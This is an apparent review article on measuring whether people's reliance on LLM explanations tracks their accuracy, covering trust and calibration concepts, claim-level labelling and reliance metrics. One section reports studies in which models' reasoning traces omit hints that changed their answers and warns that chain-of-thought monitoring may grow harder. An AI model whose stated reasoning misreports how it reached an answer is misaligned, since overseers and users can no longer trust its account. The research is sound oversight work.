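# Measuring whether user reliance on AI-generated explanations tracks their accuracy

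## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, usually give reasons along with their answers, and people read those reasons partly to decide whether to believe the answer. Researchers want to know whether reading the reasons helps people accept answers more often when the answer and its reasons are right than when they are wrong. Their concepts, including trust, reliance and calibration, come mostly from older research on how pilots, ships' crews and plant operators work with automated machinery.

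Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether all people are born with fingerprints, and it wrongly says yes. People with adermatoglyphia, a rare genetic condition, have smooth fingertips from birth. The chatbot's explanation still reads like a competent encyclopedia entry. It says that fingerprints form between the 10th and 16th weeks of gestation through an interaction of genes and environment, and that even identical twins have distinct prints. It also links to sources.

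The reply came from a working AI system, with at most slight changes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed it to participants in an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Participants could click the links but not search the web, and they had to submit their own answer. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so most participants had little to go on besides the text they were shown.

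A single decision shows very little. Someone who rejects the fingerprint answer may know about the condition, or may reject everything a chatbot produces. Suppose instead that the same person sees the model's answers to 100 questions, 70 of them correct and 30 incorrect. If she accepts 63 of the correct answers and 6 of the incorrect ones, her acceptance rates are 90% and 20%, and her reliance tracks accuracy well. If she accepts 63 and 27, both rates are 90%, and the explanations did not help her tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Explanations do sometimes contain evidence that an answer is wrong. Another wrong answer in the same experiment was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. A reader who divides the first figure by the second has grounds to reject the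 answer.

### Use, misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function and managers install the automation without due regard for the performance of the people who work with it.

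The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Both examples appear in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that supplies most of the vocabulary in this field.

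Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on false alarms, and many false alarms on designers who ignored how rare the alarming condition was. For example, if a warning light catches 99% of engine faults but also comes on in 1% of healthy flights, and one flight in a thousand has a fault, about ten of every eleven warnings are false. A crew that learns to ignore the light will usually be right to do so. Language models can cause the opposite problem, because readers have little reason to look for errors when a model is nearly always right.

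Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, apply the older ideas of misuse and disuse to language models, calling them overreliance and underreliance. One of their examples of overreliance is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had made up. Underreliance leaves less evidence because it consists of people ignoring good answers.

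### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

Before Lee and See, researchers used "trust" to mean an expectation about how someone will behave, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to them, or actual dependence on them. Lee and See distinguished these meanings using Ajzen and Fishbein's framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, so a person relies on a chatbot when she gives its answer as her own, whether or not she trusts it.

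Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Reliance also depends on workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and the time available. A student with an hour left before a deadline may paste in an answer she half distrusts. A chemist who trusts the same model may not use it because typing the question takes longer than working out the answer.

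Self-confidence has a particularly strong influence on reliance. Operators tended to keep manual control when they were confident in themselves and doubted the machine, and to use the automation when the opposite was true. This confidence can be unfounded. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, even though the system's performance was derived from their own behaviour and was exactly as good.

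A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. In another 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the others, the opposite of what one would expect from their scores.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured both attitude and behaviour. Each of the 800 participants read one chain of reasoning that led to a model's verdict on whether the conduct in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in many of the chains. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements. Trust ratings correlated positively with agreement (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation)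 and negatively with spotting errors (−0.45).

That negative correlation is partly to be expected, since anyone who finds an error has good reason to trust less. The result about tone is more informative. When the researchers reworded chains to include phrases such as "without doubt", participants flagged fewer errors but their trust ratings hardly changed, so measuring trust alone would have missed the effect.

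### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can be high or low, and it can also vary in how well it fits the thing trusted. Lee and See describe this fit with three properties.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. If a chatbot gets six in ten tax questions right, someone who expects it to get nine right overtrusts it, and someone who expects three distrusts it. For experiments, it helps to use a narrower, measurable definition, which is how closely people's confidence in a set of answers matches how often those answers are right.

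Resolution is how precisely a user's trust distinguishes between levels of model performance. Her trust has poor resolution if her confidence drops only from 80% to 75% when she moves from school arithmetic, where the model is almost never wrong, to obscure case law, where it is wrong half the time.

Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. A person with high functional specificity might trust a model's translations but still check every reference it supplies. Trust can also be specific in time, as when the same person grows warier after the chatbot loses web access mid-conversation.

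A person can be well calibrated but have no resolution. If someone is 90% confident in every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time, her confidence is correct on average but doesn't help her decide which answers to reject. Each explanation accompanies a single answer, so explanations would have to help people judge answers individually.

### High reliance and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, distinguish two ways people fail to do this. They may rely on advice at the wrong overall rate, or they may be unable to tell which advice to follow. A blanket warning can correct the overall rate without helping people tell good advice from bad. In their experiment, 400 people answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans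 in a jar, with advice from a language model. Measures meant to reduce overreliance did reduce it, but generally by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice.

Simple scores hide whether reliance tracks accuracy. In the table, three people each see 100 of a system's answers, 90 correct and 10 incorrect. A judgement counts as right when the person accepts a correct answer or rejects an incorrect one. The last column shows how the same habits would score with a system that is right only half the time.

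| User | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Right judgements, 90% system | Right judgements, 50% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 50% |
| Accepts nine in ten at random | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 82% | 50% |
| Tells most of them apart | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 89% | 85% |

The user who accepts everything is right 90% of the time, and would be even without reading the outputs. She has no discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, regardless of how readily a user accepts outputs in general. The only user in the table who can tell them apart scores one point lower, and her skill is visible in the scores only with the weaker system.

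In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave each participant four correct and four incorrect answers. They reasoned that with a near-perfect system, people who trust everything are mostly right, so every kind of explanation appears to work.

The first user can reasonably accept every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time if errors do little harm and checking is slow. But the explanations contributed nothing to her success, and this policy will fail her when she moves to questions that the system handles badly.

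### The explanations people now see

Kim and colleagues use "explanation" in its everyday sense, to mean the supporting details that indicate why an answer is correct. An explanation is faithful if it also describes how the model actually reached its answer, but an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful.

Palod and colleagues illustrate several kinds of explanation with one calculus problem, an integral whose value is π²/4 − 2. One kind is a justification written after the answer. They took an answer from one model, DeepSeek R1, and used a prompt that presupposed it was correct to have a second model, DeepSeek V3, explain why. For the integral, V3 wrote a tidy derivation that ends at the right option.

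A reasoning trace, the text that some models generate before they answer, looks quite different. R1's trace for the integral is long and untidy. It contains a shortcut for integrals of this type, then a question about whether the shortcut always holds, a fresh derivation, the integration itself and finally some deliberation about how to format the answer. Palod and colleagues caution against reading a trace as a record of the model's computation, which is easy to do because the trace comes before the answer.

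Most users of commercial systems see at best a summary of such a trace. In the calculus example, a third model summarised R1's trace in a short paragraph and left out the line doubting the shortcut. Anthropic says in its documentation that the "thinking" text shown with its Claude models is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that a setting controls whether the summary appears. *Extended thinking*, an earlier Anthropic guide for developers, gives preventing misuse as a reason for summarising. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers raw traces from the company's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI adds that its hosted models will not offer raw traces "for the time being".

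Cited sources are the remaining kind, and the only one that points outside the model's own text. Kim and colleagues grant that sources might count as part of an explanation, but treat them separately to present their results more simply. Readers can follow the links to check an answer, though the links vary in quality. In the study's materials, a reply about whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first cites a diving shop's page about jellyfish, while the wrong answer about fingerprints links to a US government site on genetics.

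A justification written after the answer is normally one-sided, arguing only for the answer given. Palod and colleagues also tried a two-sided text that argued both for and against the answer. For the integral, where the answer was right, the case against it lists mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting to halve a term.

Earlier studies gave people much less to read. Some used an alarm that was either on or off. Others used a heatmap, which colours the parts of an X-ray that weighed most in a classifier's output, or a feature list, which ranks the factors behind a loan decision, such as income or age. Engineers derived heatmaps and feature lists from the workings of the system to show how it reached its output. Palod and colleagues describe the task then as getting users to trust reliable systems that did not communicate in the users' language. Language models write fluently,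 but their answers are not guaranteed to be correct, and readers may respond to how well a text reads as much as to whether it is true.

People who relied on alarms could also learn from the alarms' mistakes. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop in which people rely on automation, watch what it does, and adjust their trust. A crew that responds to a false fire alarm finds no fire, and so learns that the alarm was wrong. Someone who accepts the chatbot's answer about fingerprints will probably never hear of adermatoglyphia, and so will have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

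## Deciding what counts as an accurate explanation

Researchers have to establish what was right before they can score reliance. Most studies label only the final answer. Palod and colleagues, for example, scored participants on whether they could tell when DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, but did not score the explanations as sound or unsound.

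Each explanation needs three separate labels: whether the answer is correct, whether the stated facts and steps are correct, and whether the text is faithful to how the model reached its answer. If researchers label only the answer, they can measure whether people accept right answers more often than wrong ones, but not whether people rely more on accurate explanations, because a right answer can come with bad reasons and a wrong one with mostly good reasons.

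Suppose a user asks whether Canberra or Cape Town is further south. The answer is Canberra, at 35.3° south compared with 33.9° for Cape Town. Here are four explanations a model might give.

| Explanation | Answer | Facts and steps |
|---|---|---|
| A. Canberra is at 35.3° south and Cape Town at 33.9°, so Canberra. | Right | All correct |
| B. Canberra is at 35.3° south and Cape Town at 31.9°, so Canberra. | Right | One false fact |
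| C. Cape Town is a port at 33.9° south. Canberra is an inland city in south-eastern Australia, at 33.3°. So Cape Town. | Wrong | One false fact, the others true |
| D. Penguins breed near Cape Town and kangaroos live around Canberra, so Cape Town. | Wrong | Facts true, conclusion does not follow |

A participant who knows Cape Town's latitude might reject explanation B and its answer along with it. A study that labels only the answers as right or wrong would count this as underreliance, even though she caught a real mistake in the explanation.

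The table has no row for a wrong answer with flawless reasoning because true premises and valid steps always lead to a true conclusion. If the answer is wrong, the explanation must contain a false fact, a bad step or a gap. An explanation for a right answer can contain these flaws too.

None of these labels establishes whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose the user had mentioned that her teacher favours Canberra, and this made the model switch its answer from Cape Town. If the model then wrote explanation A, the explanation would be true but unfaithful, because the latitudes did not produce the answer. Explanation C could be faithful if the model did rely on a wrong latitude. An unfaithful A does no harm to someone who only wants to know which city is further south, but it misleads someone deciding whether to trust the model's next geography answer, because the model may follow the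 teacher again when the teacher is wrong.

### Labelling claim by claim

Labellers begin by splitting the text into claims, where a claim is anything that could be false while the rest stayed true. The second sentence of explanation C contains three claims: that Canberra is inland, that it is in south-eastern Australia, and that it lies at 33.3° south. Mathematical explanations are most naturally split into steps.

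Labelers check each factual claim against a source chosen beforehand, such as an atlas, and don't treat the model's own links as sufficient. They judge each step by whether it follows from the lines above it, taking those lines as given. Otherwise one early mistake would make every later line count as wrong, and the labels would not show where the first mistake occurred. Answer keys need checking too. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that about 6.7% of the keyed answers in MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, are wrong.

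The labellers also mark which claims the answer depends on. They can test whether an error matters by correcting it and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Correcting Cape Town's latitude in explanation B still leaves Canberra further south, but correcting Canberra's latitude in explanation C reverses the conclusion. An added claim that Cape Town is the southernmost point of Africa would also be false (Cape Agulhas is), but the argument would not depend on it.

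Writing this test down helps because people's intuitions about which steps matter vary widely. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked participants which step of a model's reasoning led most directly to the answer. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on how the reasoning was laid out. These participants were untrained, but a labeller without a rule has to make the same judgement.

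Two people should label everything independently, without seeing the participants' responses. The percentage of claims on which they agree can be misleading when most claims are true. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Suppose two labellers each mark 90 of 100 claims true and 10 false. They agree that 83 are true and 3 are false, so p_o is 0.86. p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which makes kappa about 0.22. They agree on only 3 of the 17 claims that at least one of them marked false. The study should report the kappa calculated before the labellers resolved their disagreements by discussion.

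Because many explanations will be only partly correct, it is better to sort explanations by how their errors affect the answer than to score them by the percentage of claims that are true. The three categories are explanations with no errors, those whose errors don't change the answer, and those with at least one error that does. A percentage score would rank explanation C, with four true claims out of five, above explanation B, with one out of two, even though C leads to the wrong answer. A model could also raise its score by adding true but irrelevant facts. If an analysis needs a single yes-or-no label, researchers should fix the rule for assigning it before collecting data, then report whether a stricter or looser rule changes the result.

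Omissions and claims that nobody can check each need their own label. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of systems that answer from retrieved documents, included one type of explanation that pointed out relevant points the response had left out. Labeling each claim separately also lets researchers see which parts of a long text a person adopts.

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) surveyed users who were shown such labels. Participants preferred a design that highlighted every phrase according to a factuality score, and they trusted text marked this way more than unmarked text. Numbered references also raised trust, but did not make it easier to judge whether the response was accurate.

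### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

To test whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its answer, researchers change the model's input and see how this affects its answer. Checking the explanation's facts against a reference such as an atlas cannot show this. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date by adding biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features swayed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

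Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar method in 2025 on models that write reasoning traces. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so looking thorough is not evidence that a trace is faithful.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed that option was correct. Young defined the faithfulness rate as the share of switches to the hinted option in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

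Every hint pointed to a wrong option, so these answers were wrong, but in 69.7% of them the reasoning was still faithful in this limited sense. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that suggests right answers with unfaithful reasons are common. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In Young's results, more accurate models tended to be more faithful, but with large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B got almost the same share of unhinted questions right, 85.0% and 84.6%, but their faithfulness rates were 84.9% and 68.3%.

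These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young's main figure of 69.7% came from using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6%. For the hint about the professor, the two figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any matching mention, whereas Young asked Sonnet whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds could therefore pass the keyword search and fail Sonnet's test.

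DeepSeek R1's faithfulness rate was also far higher in Young's study than in Chen's (74.8% against 39%). Young lists more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model as likely reasons. A faithfulness rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and what counted as acknowledgement.

Which text participants will read also matters. In Young's rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces contained acknowledgements, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A study that shows people only the final answer therefore can't use a faithfulness label based on the trace. Even the trace may not show how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal activity which found that some models settle on an answer early, then generate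 reasoning that reads as if the answer were still undecided.

Newer models may depend less on written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining, measured by how well a model predicts text, to better reasoning without written steps. Some changes to model architecture also improve this ability. Other parts of training can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a similar warning, based on pre-release tests.

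A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may still write correct steps that had little to do with its answer. Faithfulness rates from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models. Researchers who need to label faithfulness can take their study materials from a hint experiment, where they know at least one thing that swayed the model. A trace that acknowledges the hint may still misreport everything else. Researchers who cannot run such a test should leave faithfulness unlabelled and not call an explanation faithful just because its facts are correct.

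### Why participants' impressions cannot replace the labels

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters using AI assistants to choose a headline. The responses came with 11 styles of explanation, including some that the researchers had prompted the model to make false. When participants rated responses one at a time, their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60). When they ranked responses side by side, they placed those with false justifications below those with ordinary ones, but above a response that only assured them the model had thought carefully.

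Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated trust rather than behaviour, and that they assumed without testing that the ordinary justifications were faithful. A non-significant difference also does not show that the ratings were equal. But chatbot users normally see one response at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to ordinary use than the rankings.

Comparing responses doesn't always help, either. In *Trust Me on This*, participants saw two responses to the same query, one of objectively higher quality, and did not always trust the better one more. Showing supporting passages raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions.

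### Asking people to find the faulty step

When each step of an explanation is labeled as correct or incorrect, researchers can test whether participants find the error, which is more demanding than testing whether they accept the explanation. A participant may reject a faulty explanation on a vague suspicion, or because she misread a correct step. If she can identify the wrong step, she has probably understood the problem.

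Lim and colleagues ran this test with 50 participants recruited from university courses. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic word problems, factual questions that draw on several documents, and logic puzzles, and present each solution in six formats. They kept the 27 of 140 problems for which all six versions reached the right answer. They made 42 faulty versions from nine of these problems, planting one error in each. Each participant judged one problem in all six formats, some of which contained an error, and either picked the faulty step, answered "no error", or said they could not tell.

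The formats were a direct answer, a plain sequence of steps, several independently sampled chains of reasoning with a majority vote, a plan followed by its execution, a series of ordered subproblems, and a general template applied to the problem.

| Format | Preferred overall | Errors detected | False alarms on correct text | Right step found | Willingness to verify (1 = definitely, 5 = would not) |
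|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 1.84 |
| Plain steps | 11 | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 2.44 |
| Several chains | 0 | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 2.30 |
| Plan and execution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 2.64 |
| Subproblems | 11 | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 2.46 |
| Template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 2.48 |

Five participants had no overall preference. The counts of detected errors and false alarms include people who said they could not tell. The next column includes only those who picked a step in a faulty text. The counts for several chains are larger because participants judged each chain separately.

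Detection was above 90% in every format and almost identical for the plain steps and the template. But of the people who picked a step, 95% found the right one in the plain steps and only 52% did in the template. Scoring detection alone would have credited nearly half of that template group with catching an error when they had objected to the wrong line.

The most popular format, a plan and its execution, also did poorly here, at 57%. Participants were partly right about the subproblem format. More of them chose it than any other as the easiest for locating errors, and they did locate errors well with it, but it also had the highest rate of false alarms. Lim and colleagues emphasise that this rate, 20.8%, was about 2.7 times the 7.7% for plain steps, but the rates represent only five cases and two. If the formats were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 24% of the time,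 according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. For finding the right step, the corresponding probability for plain steps against a plan and its execution is about 0.4%, so that difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

Participants rated their willingness to verify on a separate problem. They leaned towards checking in every format, most strongly for direct answers and least for a plan and its execution. Asked how far they would rely on the reasoning in a real decision, they gave the plan format 3.88 out of 5, second to 4.04 for plain steps. Lim and colleagues see a calibration risk in this combination of high trust and low willingness to verify. The evidence is thin, because these two formats differ by only 0.2 points in willingness to verify, while individual ratings varied widely. The planted errors also appeared only in the error-finding problem, so the ratings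 do not show whether people would trust faulty reasoning less.

The materials also limit the comparison. The formats differ in length and wording, and a direct answer has few steps to choose from. For the factual questions, only the subproblem and template formats contained planted errors.

Participants who picked a step in a faulty text also said whether the error affected the final answer. In 148 of 153 cases they said yes, which Lim and colleagues scored as the correct response. Someone who assumes that any error affects the answer would therefore score as well as someone who traces its consequences. Including some errors that don't affect the answer, like the wrong latitude for Cape Town in explanation B, would distinguish these two kinds of reader.

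## Recording whether a user relied on the explanation

The simplest record of reliance is agreement, meaning how often a participant's answer matches the AI's after she has seen it. Agreement is easy to collect because each participant answers each question only once. But it also counts cases where she would have given the same answer without help.

These coincidences can make reliance appear to track accuracy when it does not. Suppose a participant answers a set of true-or-false questions without reading the AI's answers and gets 60% right. She will agree with the AI 60% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, because she then agrees only if she is wrong too. She therefore appears to accept the AI's correct answers more often than its incorrect ones.

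A comparison group that gets no advice solves part of this problem. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better deal. Some chose alone, while others got advice from a chatbot, a chatbot presented as a bank's, or a human adviser (University of Bayreuth, 2026). The chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the other. Coincidence cannot easily explain these differences, because people who would have picked the promoted fund anyway should be about as common in every group.

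The size of such a shift depends on how many people would have chosen the recommended option anyway. If 60% of people choose the better fund without advice and 80% do so with it, the advice has produced an increase of 20 points out of a possible 40, or half of those who would otherwise have chosen badly. This is a net figure, because someone who distrusts chatbots and picks the opposite fund cancels out someone who follows the advice. The comparison doesn't identify either of them.

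### Asking for an answer before and after the advice

Researchers ask each participant the same question twice, first alone and then after showing them the advice, to see who changes their answer. In studies of advice-taking, this setup is known as the judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually report a switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the participant changed to the AI's answer. If she disagrees with the AI on 20 questions and adopts its answer on 8 of them, her switch rate is 40%. Researchers calculate the rate separately for correct and incorrect AI answers. They should also count switches to a third option, since these may mean that the explanation made her reconsider but didn't persuade her.

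The switch rate leaves out every question on which the user and the AI agreed from the start. An explanation may have stopped the user from double-checking a wrong answer they both gave, but the switch rate doesn't capture that effect.

A participant may switch to correct AI answers more often than to incorrect ones even if the explanations taught her nothing. If a question has one right answer, a correct AI answer can conflict only with a wrong first answer, which she was probably less sure of. An incorrect AI answer can also conflict with a right first answer, which she had good reason to keep. Comparing cases in which she was equally confident at first reduces this problem.

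For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far someone moved:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the initial estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and the final estimate is 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it entirely. People typically move about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, according to a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal that Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) cite in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

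The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, a small revision can produce a large weight. Someone who starts at 58, sees advice of 60 and ends at 62 gets a weight of 2. Someone who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Researchers often cut such values back to 0 or 1, and they should decide on the rule before seeing the data. Averages can also be ambiguous, since a mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway to the advice or one in which half the people adopted it and half ignored it.

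In a dissertation on 384 people making investment decisions, Roberts found that the weight they gave to advice depended on its direction. If most of the wrong advice in a study is too high and most of the right advice is lower than people expect, a preference for lower advice could look like an ability to spot errors.

Whether a person should follow numerical advice also depends on their first guess. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, one jar held 403 chickpeas. If the model's estimate is 300, a participant who first guessed 200 gets closer to the true number by adopting it, while one who guessed 400 gets further away. Both have a weight of 1 if they adopt the estimate. Bo and colleagues used five levels of advice, from very low to very high, to balance helpful and harmful cases.

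They asked people to answer first to imitate a student who tries a problem before checking with ChatGPT. They also argued that paid online participants who see the advice immediately have less reason to engage, which can make overreliance look artificially high. They paid bonuses for correct answers at both stages to give participants some reason to take the first answer seriously, since a careless first answer would be easy to abandon and would inflate the switch rate.

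Many people ask a chatbot before thinking about the question themselves, and for them a single answer given after seeing the advice may be a more realistic test than one answer before it and another after. Committing to an answer first could make people notice errors they would otherwise have missed, or it could make them defend that answer against good advice. Being asked again might also suggest to some that they are supposed to change their minds. Researchers can check for these effects by randomly assigning some participants to answer only once, after the advice, and comparing the two groups' final answers.

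### Adding the explanation as a third stage

The two-stage procedure does not show whether a participant relied on the explanation or only on the answer. A participant who switches from Cape Town to Canberra after seeing the model's reply may have been convinced by the latitudes in the explanation, or she may have accepted the answer without reading the explanation.

In a three-stage procedure, the user answers alone, answers again after seeing only the AI's answer, and answers a third time after reading the explanation. Suppose the user's first estimate is 40 and the AI's is 60. The user moves to 50 after seeing the AI's answer and to 55 after reading the explanation. The weight of advice is 0.5 at the second stage and 0.75 at the third, so the explanation added 0.25. A two-stage study, which shows the answer and explanation together, would have recorded only the 0.75 and could not have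 separated their effects.

Researchers can also measure an explanation's effect by showing explanations to only half the participants, but this gives an average difference between groups. The three-stage procedure is the only one described here that isolates the explanation's added effect on a single decision.

Recording an extra answer after participants see the AI's answer but before they read its explanation is most useful when the explanation makes someone reject the AI's answer. Suppose a participant first answers Canberra, switches to Cape Town after seeing the AI's answer, and then returns to Canberra after reading an explanation about penguins and kangaroos. The explanation has helped her reject a wrong answer, which is what researchers hope to find. A two-stage study would record only that she started and finished with Canberra, making her indistinguishable from someone who ignored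 the AI.

The third answer may differ from the second because the participant has had longer to think. Researchers can measure this effect by asking for a third answer on some questions without showing an explanation, then subtract it. A participant who adopts the AI's answer at the second stage cannot move any closer to it, so an explanation that reassures her won't change her answer, though it may raise her confidence. Commercial chatbots also seldom wait for the user to respond to an answer before explaining it. A person who has already accepted the answer may read the explanation less critically than someone who sees both together.

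To test whether the explanation's added effect depends on accuracy, researchers also need to vary the explanation while keeping the answer the same. They might show some participants the correct latitudes for Canberra and Cape Town and others a version with one latitude wrong. If both versions influence people equally, participants are responding to the presence of reasons, or to how the reasons read, not to whether they are true.

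### Judgements, confidence and signs of checking

Researchers can ask participants to judge whether the AI's answer is correct instead of asking for their own answer, as Palod and colleagues did with engineering exam problems. This method suits questions that most participants could not attempt alone. However, it records what participants believe, which may not match what they would do. A nurse who believes that a dosage is probably right may still look it up before giving the drug. Asking for a judgement can also make participants more wary than usual, since chatbot users are not normally asked to mark the replies.

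Asking about the answer and the explanation separately lets a reader who notices the wrong latitude for Cape Town reject the explanation and still accept the answer, Canberra.

Confidence ratings can detect changes even when users keep their original answer. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people assessed their own judgements when a recommendation presented as coming from AI disagreed with them. The conflicting advice was linked to lower confidence, and the drop was larger among people who rejected it. A switch rate would have counted these people as unaffected. Someone who comes to doubt a correct answer may act on it less firmly, or give it up the next time it is challenged.

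A click on a source shows that a participant took a step towards checking, but not that she read the page or that it settled the matter. The absence of a click is even harder to interpret, because participants have no reason to open a link if they trust the reply completely or already know it is wrong. Click records also miss any checking done outside the study. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants who overrode the AI had looked elsewhere, so it is impossible to tell from their data who trusted their own memory and who ran a web search.

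Time spent on an explanation is equally ambiguous. A participant who spends two minutes on one may be checking each step, struggling with the vocabulary or doing something else. Bo and colleagues found that people needed significantly longer when the advice guided them without stating the answer outright, but extra time is a burden on users as well as a possible sign of care. Time is more informative when combined with a second measure, such as whether people who spend longer also find more of the planted errors.

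Follow-up questions reveal more, but somebody has to read them, because a simple count would not distinguish doubt from acceptance. "Where does that latitude come from?" suggests doubt, while "What is Canberra like in winter?" suggests that the user has accepted the answer.

### Trust questionnaires and stated preferences

Many studies also measure trust, often with a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They collected words that people associated with trusting or distrusting other people and machines. They then grouped the words statistically and turned the groups into 12 statements about "the system". Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Five of the statements express distrust, for instance that the system is deceptive. Researchers usually reverse the ratings for these five and combine all 12 into one score.

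The single score assumes that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann reported in 2023 that responses about AI fitted two separate factors better than one. Someone who trusts a chatbot for recipes but is wary of its legal citations might agree with both the trust and the distrust statements and score in the middle, like somebody with no opinion. The distrust statements also come first, and Gutzwiller and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the scale may be biased towards positive scores. Jian and colleagues built it from ratings of words, so a high score was never calibrated against how often people accept a machine's output.

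Several of the statements fit language models poorly. One is that the system provides security, which applies to an alarm but hardly to a chatbot answering a geography question. The statements about reliability and dependability each get a single rating, even though a system may be excellent at arithmetic and poor on obscure films. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day will agree with the statement that she is familiar with the system, which raises her trust score whether or not daily use has taught her when to doubt the replies. The statements about deceit, intent and integrity have respondents judge the system's character, and polite, fluent text could affect those ratings without being more accurate.

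The scale also covers the system as a whole. Researchers studying explanations need to know how a user judged each explanation, which a questionnaire at the end of the session cannot show. Shorter questions after each item can, though they still measure the user's attitude rather than reliance.

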